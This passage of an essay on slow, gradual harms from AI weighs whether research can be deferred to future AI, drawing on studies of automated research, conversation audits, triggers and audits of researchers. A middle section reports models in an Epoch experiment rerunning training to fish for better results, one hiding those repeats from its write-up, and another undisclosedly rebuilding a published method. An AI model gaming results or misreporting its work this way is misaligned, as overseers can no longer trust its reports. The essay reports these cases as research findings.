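Davidson, who also thinks the problem can wait, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose its economic power. As long as AI systems own nothing, all the income goes to the people who own the companies, land and computers. Even if AI systems earned wages, Davidson expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, since anyone could make more copies. The AI systems would then have nothing left to save, and governments could tax whatever they earned at more than 50%. A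 commenter objected that companies face competition too, yet some make a profit and grow.

Davidson makes a similar argument about politics. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies are few enough to strike a deal, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Davidson therefore thinks it more likely that a few owners, executives and officials would end up with power than that all humans would lose it.

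A defender of the disempowerment scenario replied that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. Another commenter pointed out that kings resisted this loss of power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II fled the country. This supports Davidson's argument, because people at the top tend to notice when someone is taking their power away.

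That may settle what happens to the people at the top, but it does little for everyone else. If someone is wrongly refused benefits and can't get the decision reversed, it doesn't help them that a few people have the power to reverse it.

Most people own too little to live on. The Federal Reserve estimates that the poorer half of American households hold only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Their income from it would then not depend on a new political decision each year.

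A public investment fund that pays every adult an income is one of the better ideas in the debate, but it would take years to build. To pay each adult £10,000 a year from returns of 5%, a government would need to build up £200,000 per adult. If it paid in £4,000 per adult each year and reinvested the returns, that would take about 26 years. If AI raised returns to 15%, nine years would be enough. Either way, several governments in a row would have to keep paying in while the people who benefited were losing the bargaining power to insist on it.

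Taxes and shares also depend on a state that enforces the rules. Davidson asked why this would be a bigger worry than it is today. A commenter answered that workers whose savings are stolen can keep earning, but pensioners whose pensions are stolen may starve because they have no work to fall back on.

Truthful AI advisers could also help poorer people, by telling a claimant which rule an agency had misapplied and helping thousands of others in the same position find one another. But the claimant would still need a court or a minister with some reason to listen.

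### Pensioners

Pensioners are the best example of people who have political influence without working. Most of them have stopped working, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians in rich democracies court them. Since 2011, British governments have usually raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, a commitment that was not won through strikes.

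Pensions have survived for decades even though governments don't need pensioners' labour. This suggests that votes can protect a large group, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that governments listen only to people whose labour they need. But pensioners have advantages that a jobless population might lack. Many own their homes. Younger voters also have their own reasons to defend pensions, because they would otherwise have to support their parents and most workers expect to retire one day.

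Pensioners can keep political influence without a job, but they live in countries where other people still work. The state that pays them depends on those workers for taxes, and on human officials and police officers who have parents of their own. Their example therefore doesn't show whether a whole population could keep its influence without jobs.

### The researchers who build AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of machine-learning researchers, who may lose their bargaining power unusually early. These researchers have leverage over AI companies because the companies can't build better models without them, but that leverage ends when AI can do their work.

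Employees in the industry have used such leverage successfully. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, about a dozen resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within days. Their demand had little to do with slow harms, but a threat of that size could have won other concessions.

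If the same employees made the same threat after AI had taken over most of their work, the board could accept their resignations. Researchers who want a company to let outsiders study the effects of its products, for instance, would do better to ask while it still needs them. They would also need a commitment that a court or regulator can enforce because, by Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, a company that makes a promise under pressure has little reason to keep it once the pressure has gone.

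## Would a much larger, AI-assisted research effort still arrive in time?

If AI can do most of a machine-learning researcher's job, AI researchers would lose their leverage. But AI could then perhaps do most of a social scientist's job too, which could end the shortage of people who study slow harms. A field of a few dozen people could produce as much as thousands do now.

Whether a much larger, AI-assisted research effort would arrive in time depends on which parts of the timing condition AI shortens: the wait until a harm is salient, research time, or enactment time. AI has already cut research time enormously for some questions. Slow harms raise different kinds of questions, and part of the delay in answering them doesn't depend on how fast anyone can think.

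### A proof in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that become infinite after a finite time. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's internal systems proved that it can. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent working without a break. The result was controversial, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes, but the dispute is about credit.

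The problem suited AI because mathematicians had stated exactly what a solution would have to prove and a computer could check the answer. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step. An agent that makes a mistake in Lean can find out quickly and try something else. It never has to wait for events in the outside world, so thousands of agents can work at once.

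AI also speeds up research on AI itself, though by much less. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, each with the help of one of two AI models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR also assessed progress inside Anthropic. Its main conclusion, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI now does some of the research.

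### Research without an answer key

AI progress is slower on tasks that can't be scored automatically. METR's original measurements showed the length of task AI can complete doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those measurements and added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new test of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

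*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen this method each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

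On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models did better, but the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, which its write-up did not mention, and still fell short of the original.

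The first two models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. Epoch's researchers caught this because they checked every result and knew what a real success looked like.

Nobody would have a benchmark for checking AI's research on a newly suspected slow harm, so people would have to check it. If AI wrote 1,000 reports a month on possible harms in public agencies, and a specialist needed two days to verify each one, the work would require 100 full-time specialists, more than now study most of these problems.

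Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors, who graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, gave them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

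Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for AI models, so a lack of time or money was not the problem. When automated reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and carried on. The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Still, repeating one test with another company's model produced nearly all the same failures.

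One of those failures would be especially dangerous in research on slow harms. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented that as a substantive finding. An agent that did the same with a few dozen benefit claims might report that wrongful refusals were not a problem at an office. The committee whose brief study found no grounds to ban leaded petrol in the 1920s made a similar mistake.

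*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on some of Epoch's everyday work, including planning research projects, and the best two scored 65% on average. A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the newest models did not meet the standard Epoch sets for its employees. These results are a poor basis for predicting what AI will be able to do in 2032, and models may well meet Epoch's standard soon. The case for starting early would therefore be weak if it depended on AI remaining poor at research.

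### What more computing can't supply

As an example with invented figures, suppose AI plans and analyses studies as well as the best social scientists and 20 times as fast. Researchers want to know whether benefits offices that keep some human caseworkers wrongly refuse fewer claims than offices that rely on AI alone. They follow both kinds of office for five years, and the legislature then acts on the results.

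| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the study | 1 year | 3 weeks |
| Following the offices | 5 years | 5 years |
| Analysing the results | 2 years | 5 weeks |
| Drafting a law | 1 year | 3 weeks |
| Consultation, votes and court challenges | 2 years | 2 years |
| Recruiting and training caseworkers | 3 years | 2 years |
| Total | 14 years | About 9 years |

If the work starts in 2032, the remedy takes effect in 2041 instead of 2046. That is still six years too late if lock-in comes in 2035, when the researchers would still be following the offices.

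Even faster AI would hardly help, because the stages that it speeds up already take less than three months in total. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law:

> overall speed-up = total time ÷ (time AI can't shorten + time AI can shorten ÷ AI's speed-up)

For the three research stages, that gives a speed-up of 8 ÷ (5 + 3 ÷ 20), or about 1.55. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.6. A ten-year study of an office would still take ten years with ten thousand agents, even though they can do a century of mathematics in four days.

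A larger study can detect a slow harm sooner. Suppose the rate of wrongful refusals rises by one percentage point a year in the offices without caseworkers and stays the same in the others. The gap is one point after one year and five points after five. The number of claims researchers have to check is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting the problem after one year instead of five would take about 25 times as many claims. AI could make that affordable by preparing the files for human reviewers.

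This works only if the harm grows steadily. If refusals get worse only after the last experienced manager retires in year 4, a study that ends after one year will miss the change, however many claims it covers.

Researchers also need people or offices that don't use AI for comparison, and these are already hard to find in some occupations. METR ran into this problem when software developers refused to work without AI. Using AI to simulate an office that had never adopted it wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers would have to specify how fast people forget and relearn a skill, which is what they wanted to find out.

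Old records can sometimes take the place of a comparison group. If the benefits agency had kept its case files from before year 1, a later AI could read 100,000 of them in a day and work out an error rate that nobody measured at the time. Even a far more intelligent AI could not do this if the agency had shredded the files to save storage.

Other records exist, but outsiders can't use them freely. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. But readers can't check that evidence, and more researchers or faster AI wouldn't change that.

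The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general version of this argument in their article on AI as a "normal technology". They see "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition" about society, because learning more usually takes experiments on people or organisations, which societies rightly limit. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very fast progress, disputes this in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took two decades, and the group attributes the difference to how much data each needs. Future AI may need far less data, and could then learn a great deal about society from what already exists, such as the few hundred million daily ChatGPT conversations.

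A larger, AI-assisted research effort could plausibly arrive in time where the evidence has already been recorded. A very capable AI might notice a pattern in old benefit claims that human researchers had missed for years. But if someone stops using AI in 2032, no record from 2033 can show whether that person will have regained a lost skill by 2037. A good forecaster could make a better guess, and governments might be wise to act on it, but opponents of a costly remedy could easily reply that nobody has seen the harm yet.

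### Can AI find the harms first?

AI might help most by getting harms noticed earlier. At the benefits agency, where nobody measured the harm until after lock-in, a second AI system could have rechecked a sample of claim decisions each week from year 1 and sent any disagreements to a caseworker.

Researchers have begun to look for slow harms in roughly this way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. The team, which included two researchers who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. One model discarded the irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from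 "none" to "severe". At five minutes per conversation, one person would have needed about 70 years of full-time work.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

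Sharma and colleagues also checked more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate and severe risks had become more common. They could not tell why. Claude may have changed, people may have begun to confide in it more, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. Even so, they detected a possible trend within about a year, whereas some environmental harms of the last century went unmeasured for decades.

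The method has large gaps. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the search for a trend had to use rated ones. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, so they usually couldn't tell what a person did next. The stronger model's ratings fell within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a one-step error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The results cover only one company's chatbot, though Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the AI so that other companies could repeat the work.

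For harms that nobody has named, the main limitation is that the researchers decided beforehand what to look for. While searching for users who treated Claude as a master, they also found users who made Claude call *them* master. A broad search can evidently turn up something unexpected, but only in the data it covers. Wrongful refusals at a benefits office or a job that a company decided not to fill would not appear in anyone's chats. Sharma and colleagues also deliberately left out most loss of skill, because they don't count it as disempowering unless people need the skill to see the world accurately or live by their values.

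AI could in principle also choose which questions to study. For example, it might read a government's procurement contracts and suggest which offices are about to lose their last experienced staff. METR's finding about AI-designed tests is discouraging here, since much of the work of finding a new harm is deciding what to measure. An AI that became good at this would be more useful to people worried about slow harms than one that analysed their data faster.

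A larger, AI-assisted research effort would still need someone to start it and give it the records, and the benefits agency saw no reason to look for a problem. A careless search could also be falsely reassuring. If the agency trained both AI systems on its own past decisions, the systems might make the same mistakes and agree almost every time.

### Passing and carrying out a remedy

AI can draft a bill in an afternoon and list every regulation the bill would affect, but it does much less to shorten the other delays in putting a law into effect. Legislators still have to find a majority, courts have to hear both sides, and new caseworkers need practice on real claims. In the Horizon and Robodebt scandals, most of the delay came from people who didn't want to act.

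People who oppose a new rule would have AI as well. Suppose a ministry has to consider every objection to a proposed rule before adopting it. A company that supplies a benefits agency's system could use AI to submit 10,000 detailed objections in a week. The ministry could use AI to answer them just as quickly, but the company could then ask a court to decide whether any official had really considered them. The rule might take longer to pass than it would today, even though both sides would work much faster.

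AI Futures Project is more optimistic about procedure. It expects AI companies that have superintelligence to use it to overcome obstacles outside their laboratories, for example by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Some official delay is only habit, and better tools could remove it. But notice periods and hearings give people time to object, and a government without them could cause slow harms as quickly as it remedied them. A company with that much influence over officials might also use it first to remove rules on its own products.

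### Who would direct the later AI?

Kulveit's essay on shell games and flinches raises a different objection to leaving the problem to future AI. Weaker AI will already have changed the institutions that build and direct those future systems. By the time a ministry asks an AI how to restore its independence from AI, its officials may have relied on AI advice for their whole careers. They would use that advice to write the contract and to judge the new system's answers.

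Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of how this could begin. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe risks than to conversations in general. A company that trained its next model to earn such ratings could make the problem worse while its customers became more satisfied. Ratings were lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation highly.

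The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that stands in for human ratings when a company trains a chatbot. They used 360 prompts chosen to elicit unhealthy answers from Claude. Selecting the responses that the preference model scored highest did not make those answers much more or less common.

The opposing case is that well-aligned AI would make lock-in easier to undo. It could give people good advice about where a policy was leading and help them act together when no one wants to go first. Suppose ten law firms all want to keep training junior lawyers, but each fears that its rivals will save money by cutting their own training and then hire the people it has trained. Each firm might promise to keep its training scheme if at least seven others do the same. Lawyers could arrange such a deal now, at some expense. AI could make such deals cheap to negotiate and monitor, including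 for hundreds of other professions and for governments that fear falling behind.

This could make reversal much easier where the people involved already want a way out, but Kulveit's objection matters most where they don't. A law firm whose partners have never worked without AI may see no reason to train juniors to do so, and truthful advice about the long-term risk might not change their minds. Anyone who defers the work has to assume, more or less, that the institutions in charge will ask for good advice on this subject. The objection makes that assumption unwise, though it doesn't show that future AI will give bad advice.

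### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

The best empirical argument for waiting may be that AI will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on work with Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction software to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution was a major reason. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

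If people adopt AI slowly, its slow harms will become irreversible later than many people fear. Slow adoption would also give researchers many years to compare people who use AI with people who don't.

AI Futures Project answers that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious organisations. Doctors began typing treatment plans into ChatGPT without needing approval from a hospital board, and in one study 76% of doctors said they had used it for clinical decisions. In another survey, the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

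Figures like these don't prove dependence, since a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion once a month could easily stop. But slow harms are especially hard to study when doctors use AI without going through their hospital. Researchers know when a system bought by the hospital arrived and which doctors used it, while the hospital may have no record of chatbots that doctors use on their own phones. A group of doctors who supposedly work without AI may therefore include many who rely on it.

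Neither forecast makes it safe to wait. If the AI Futures Project is right, researchers will soon have far more powerful tools, but those tools won't shorten a five-year study, and institutions may reorganise around AI within a few years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is probably time for careful work before lock-in, but only if somebody starts it. Time alone doesn't produce a remedy, as lead additives showed by staying in American petrol for about seventy years. Narayanan recommends making society more resilient while AI spreads, which is a reason to start some of that work now.

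The two sides disagree more about planning for what comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will be better able to prepare for more advanced AI once the world they describe has arrived, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for computers. AI Futures Project replies with a list of problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled: climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and unaffordable housing. But this list is made in hindsight and leaves out preparations that turned out to be unnecessary. Late research could also help with some of these problems more than others. AI may well discover new antibiotics, which would make up for some of the delay, but it is less likely to fix housing shortages, because builders already know how to build houses.

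## What work is worth doing before the harm is visible?

Much of the work on slow harms will be easier in a few years, when AI can do more of it, but some will no longer be possible. Researchers can identify the work that needs to be done now by asking whether waiting would remove an option or make a record impossible to collect.

Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii in 1958. If he had started 20 years later, scientists could still have worked out most of the missing figures from air bubbles trapped in polar ice. But nobody will be able to find out later how well a caseworker judged claims in 2026 unless someone keeps the files or tests the caseworker now.

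| Work | What waiting would cost | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how often caseworkers make mistakes without AI | They leave, or start relying on AI | No |
| Keeping old case files | The agency may delete them | No |
| Analysing those files | Very little, if somebody keeps them | Yes |
| Agreeing on what would make the agency stop | The people who would lose by it find out who they are | No |
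| Keeping some staff in practice | Nobody is left to teach new staff | No |
| Designing a better training course | Little, while experienced trainers remain | Mostly |

Delay can also make a policy politically impossible. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use by the token (the unit of text that models process), argues that governments must pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But a government can raise a small existing tax more easily than it can create a new one, so passing the tax is more urgent than finding the best rate.

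### Recording how things are now

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that Anthropic found 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. The company could see the change only because it had taken the earlier measurement.

A single early measurement may not be enough. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people were handing tasks to its Claude chatbot more often than working on them with it. By November, people were again working with Claude more often than handing tasks to it. Anyone who had seen only the earlier figures might have predicted a steady shift towards automation. Anthropic has since begun publishing monthly data, and in April 2026 it started surveying users about how AI is changing their work (Anthropic, June 2026).

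Researchers have also begun to record who makes the decisions when people use AI. In a Stanford study of Claude use, reported on Webull, people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations. Repeating the study in 2030 would make that figure much more useful, because it would show whether the share had changed.

None of these records shows what people can do without AI. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 staff. They were among the earliest adopters of AI, so it was already late to measure how they worked before they used it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended that Anthropic's internal surveys use larger samples, better framing and more detailed answer options.

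The most detailed plan for such records concerns AI developers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions involve AI, and what their AI systems have permission to do. They warn that no single measure is enough. For example, more use of AI in important decisions might be harmless, but would be worrying if defects in the AI's work were also increasing. They also suggest showing sensitive figures only to auditors or selected officials, to protect trade secrets and staff privacy.

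Before installing an AI system, a benefits agency could estimate how often it already refuses claims wrongly by having a second caseworker decide 1,000 refused claims again. If 5% of the refusals were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. At an hour per claim, the review would take one person about seven months.

### Agreeing in advance when to act

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they suggest agreeing beforehand on a "trigger point", such as AI doing 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers. Reaching it would mark the start of a period of very fast progress driven by AI. They don't say what anyone should do once it is reached.

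It may also be hard to tell when the trigger has been reached. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic is about halfway to the trigger by the first figure and well past it by the second.

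A commenter on the Redwood Research blog objected to any measure of the fraction of work that AI does, because companies with AI take on different work. Suppose a team still runs the 100 experiments a year it always did, and AI now runs another 300 that nobody would have bothered with before. AI's share is 75%, although it has replaced nobody.

Measuring the speed of progress instead doesn't solve the problem. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later made a rough estimate that the speed had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by an increase of 1.3 times or 3 times, according to a summary by Globaia. If governments had agreed to act when the speed of progress doubled, they could now disagree about whether it had.

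Triggers can work for slow threats when people can measure the danger and have agreed on the response. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from flooding, tracks sea level and other indicators so that engineers can start building new defences well before London needs them. After a review in 2023, Britain's Environment Agency brought forward the deadline for raising some defences from 2065 to 2050.

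AI companies have triggers too, mostly for sudden dangers. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. So an agreed trigger can change what a company does, at least when the company can still sell the product.

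Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, neither company has proposed a level at which it would slow down. Some researchers doubt that anyone can define a good threshold. In a survey of 25 AI researchers, one said that a more concrete red line would be "more decoupled" from the risk it was meant to capture.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people instead. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research that AI had helped with and question the team responsible, which would have to explain it without AI. If nobody on the team understood an important part, work that depended on it would stop until somebody did. They suggest a trial of at least 22 audits. If a tenth of teams would fail, the chance of catching at least one is:

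> 1 − 0.9²² = 0.90, or 90%

The trial would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. No company has tried it, so nobody knows how well it would work. A team might cram for the interview, or pass it and still miss a serious fault. But a benefits agency could start asking its staff next week whether any of them can explain a particular refusal.

### Keeping a way back

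Airlines have relied on automation for decades while keeping pilots who can fly without it. The danger of losing that ability became obvious in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

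Practice may matter more for some skills than for others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. The study did not test whether regular practice prevents accidents, but it suggests that a caseworker who checks the AI's paperwork once a month may lose the harder skill of working out what a claimant's circumstances mean.

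Laws and contracts can also be easier to reverse if they expire unless somebody renews them. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, so most of the dates achieved little. The government was using one of the other two powers to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress kept renewing it until Edward Snowden revealed the collection in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

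The expiry date helped in that case because legislators had learned something since the last vote. Without new information, they may simply renew a law. An expiry date also gives politicians something to bargain with. In 2017, Texas's lieutenant governor held up a bill that was needed to keep the state's medical licensing board in existence so that he could force a special session on other issues.

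### Starting a small research field

A small field can be useful even if its members never solve the problem. After outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, a few laboratories kept studying coronaviruses. By 2017, some of them had learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs. When scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, American researchers used this earlier work to design a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received it in March.

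Money and manufacturing mattered too, and it is easy to pick a successful field in hindsight. Other laboratories have spent decades on viruses that never caused a pandemic. But the example supports Ord's advice to build capacity early, and the assumption in Cotton-Barratt's second model that early work can increase the amount of all later work.

Before slow AI harms are visible, a small research field could develop tests of what people can do without AI, keep in touch with a few dozen offices willing to join a study, and train people who could each lead a team if the field suddenly had money. Detailed remedies for particular harms can mostly wait until someone finds those harms.

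### When the benefits agency would have had to start

| Work | Latest good time to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research on how to audit such systems | Three years before year 1 | Assumes that a reliable method takes three years to develop |
| Baseline of caseworkers' mistakes | Just before year 1 | The AI system then takes over the decisions |
| Trigger for action | Before signing the contract in year 1 | The supplier and the director then have something to lose |
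| Expiry date in the contract | Year 1 | The supplier has little reason to add one later |
| Regular practice for some caseworkers | Year 1, or year 3 at the very latest | The experienced staff have gone by year 4 |
| Expiry date in the new rules | Year 7 | The legislature is writing them |

An expiry date in year 7 would have done little good by itself, because the agency no longer had caseworkers to take over.

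A trigger also has to allow for the time the agency needs to respond. Suppose the agency starts with 300 caseworkers, loses 8 a month, and needs 60 to retrain a full workforce within a year. It takes six months to hire managers and find the money to stop the losses.

> trigger level = staff needed + staff lost during the response = 60 + (8 × 6) = 108

The agency would reach that level after two years. If it waited until it had only 60 caseworkers, it would have 12 left when the losses stopped.

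Nobody at the agency suspected a problem in year 1, so it would have taken these precautions only if a general rule had required them. Such a rule would also apply to agencies whose systems worked well. At £40,000 each, 60 caseworkers cost £2.4 million a year, or £12 million over five years. If rebuilding the workforce later would cost £80 million, keeping them pays for itself when the chance of needing to rebuild is above 15% (12 ÷ 80). Keeping them could be worthwhile at a lower chance if it also prevented wrongful refusals, but an agency with good evidence that its system was sound should spend the money on something else.

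### What acting early can cost

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues call this timing problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The report is the closest thing to an official statement of this trade-off, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, though it makes no policy recommendations.

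The dilemma is most serious for restrictions. Preserving baselines is the easiest early work to defend, because a government that keeps old case files, for example, locks in very little and will have better evidence when it decides whether to do more.

Early researchers may still choose the wrong problem. Jedlička points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If a war, a political backlash or a technical obstacle stopped that progress, plans for a world without human workers might be useless, but a record of how often an office makes mistakes would still be useful.

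False alarms can lead to deaths if people stop heeding warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed people in the south-eastern United States and found that the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether they took shelter. The size of the effect is uncertain, and people may respond differently to warnings about AI.

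Searches for slow harms would probably produce many false alarms. Suppose the AI systems at 50 of 1,000 offices refuse too many claims, and a quick test flags 80% of those systems and 10% of the others. The test would flag 40 harmful systems and 95 sound ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. That would be acceptable if each alarm led only to a closer look at a few hundred files, but disastrous if each one shut down an office's AI system.

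Caution also means giving up some of AI's benefits. Claimants would still wait weeks for answers that AI could give in minutes, and some would be right to complain. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more benefit a limit on AI blocks, the harder people will try to get around it. Countries that limit AI could also lose ground to others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

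Early rules can also become locked in. In 1865 Britain required a person with a red flag to walk in front of self-propelled road vehicles, which were then mostly heavy steam engines. Parliament relaxed the flag requirement in 1878, but motorists still needed someone to walk ahead until 1896. A rule that every benefits office must keep 60 caseworkers could become just as outdated, and the caseworkers' union would have good reason to defend it. Protective rules should have expiry dates too.

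### Does any measure give a usable warning yet?

AI companies do much of the current measurement. In March 2026 Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute to give researchers and the public information about powerful AI (Anthropic launch announcement, 2026). The institute's *When AI builds itself* includes previously unreported data on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's own work. In 2025 the company also announced grants of up to $50,000 for outside research on AI's economic effects. The British government's AI Security Institute has offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from AI's wider risks.

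Companies have the best data, but they have a stake in the results. They measure AI research itself most closely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that even for AI research, nobody has real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in capability.

For the slower loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics.

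| Area | What they would measure | Why a change could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, major company decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending without supervision | A manager may approve every decision without reading it |
| Culture | The share of popular content made mainly by AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are | People may use AI to make exactly what they wanted |
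| Politics | How complex laws are, AI's role in courts, policy and security, and whether democratic methods still affect outcomes | Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI |

They would also track how influence spreads between these areas, for example through AI's role in lobbying. But they concede that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a whole economy or state serves people. Statisticians could start on some of the measures now, for instance by defining AI's share of GDP in a way that separates AI from ordinary capital.

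Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but offers the scale only as shorthand. It also does not specify how influence is divided among people, so the score could be high even if a few people had nearly all of it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect a subtle loss of control until they had already given up their authority. It suggests that multi-year studies might detect the loss sooner, once researchers have defined it properly.

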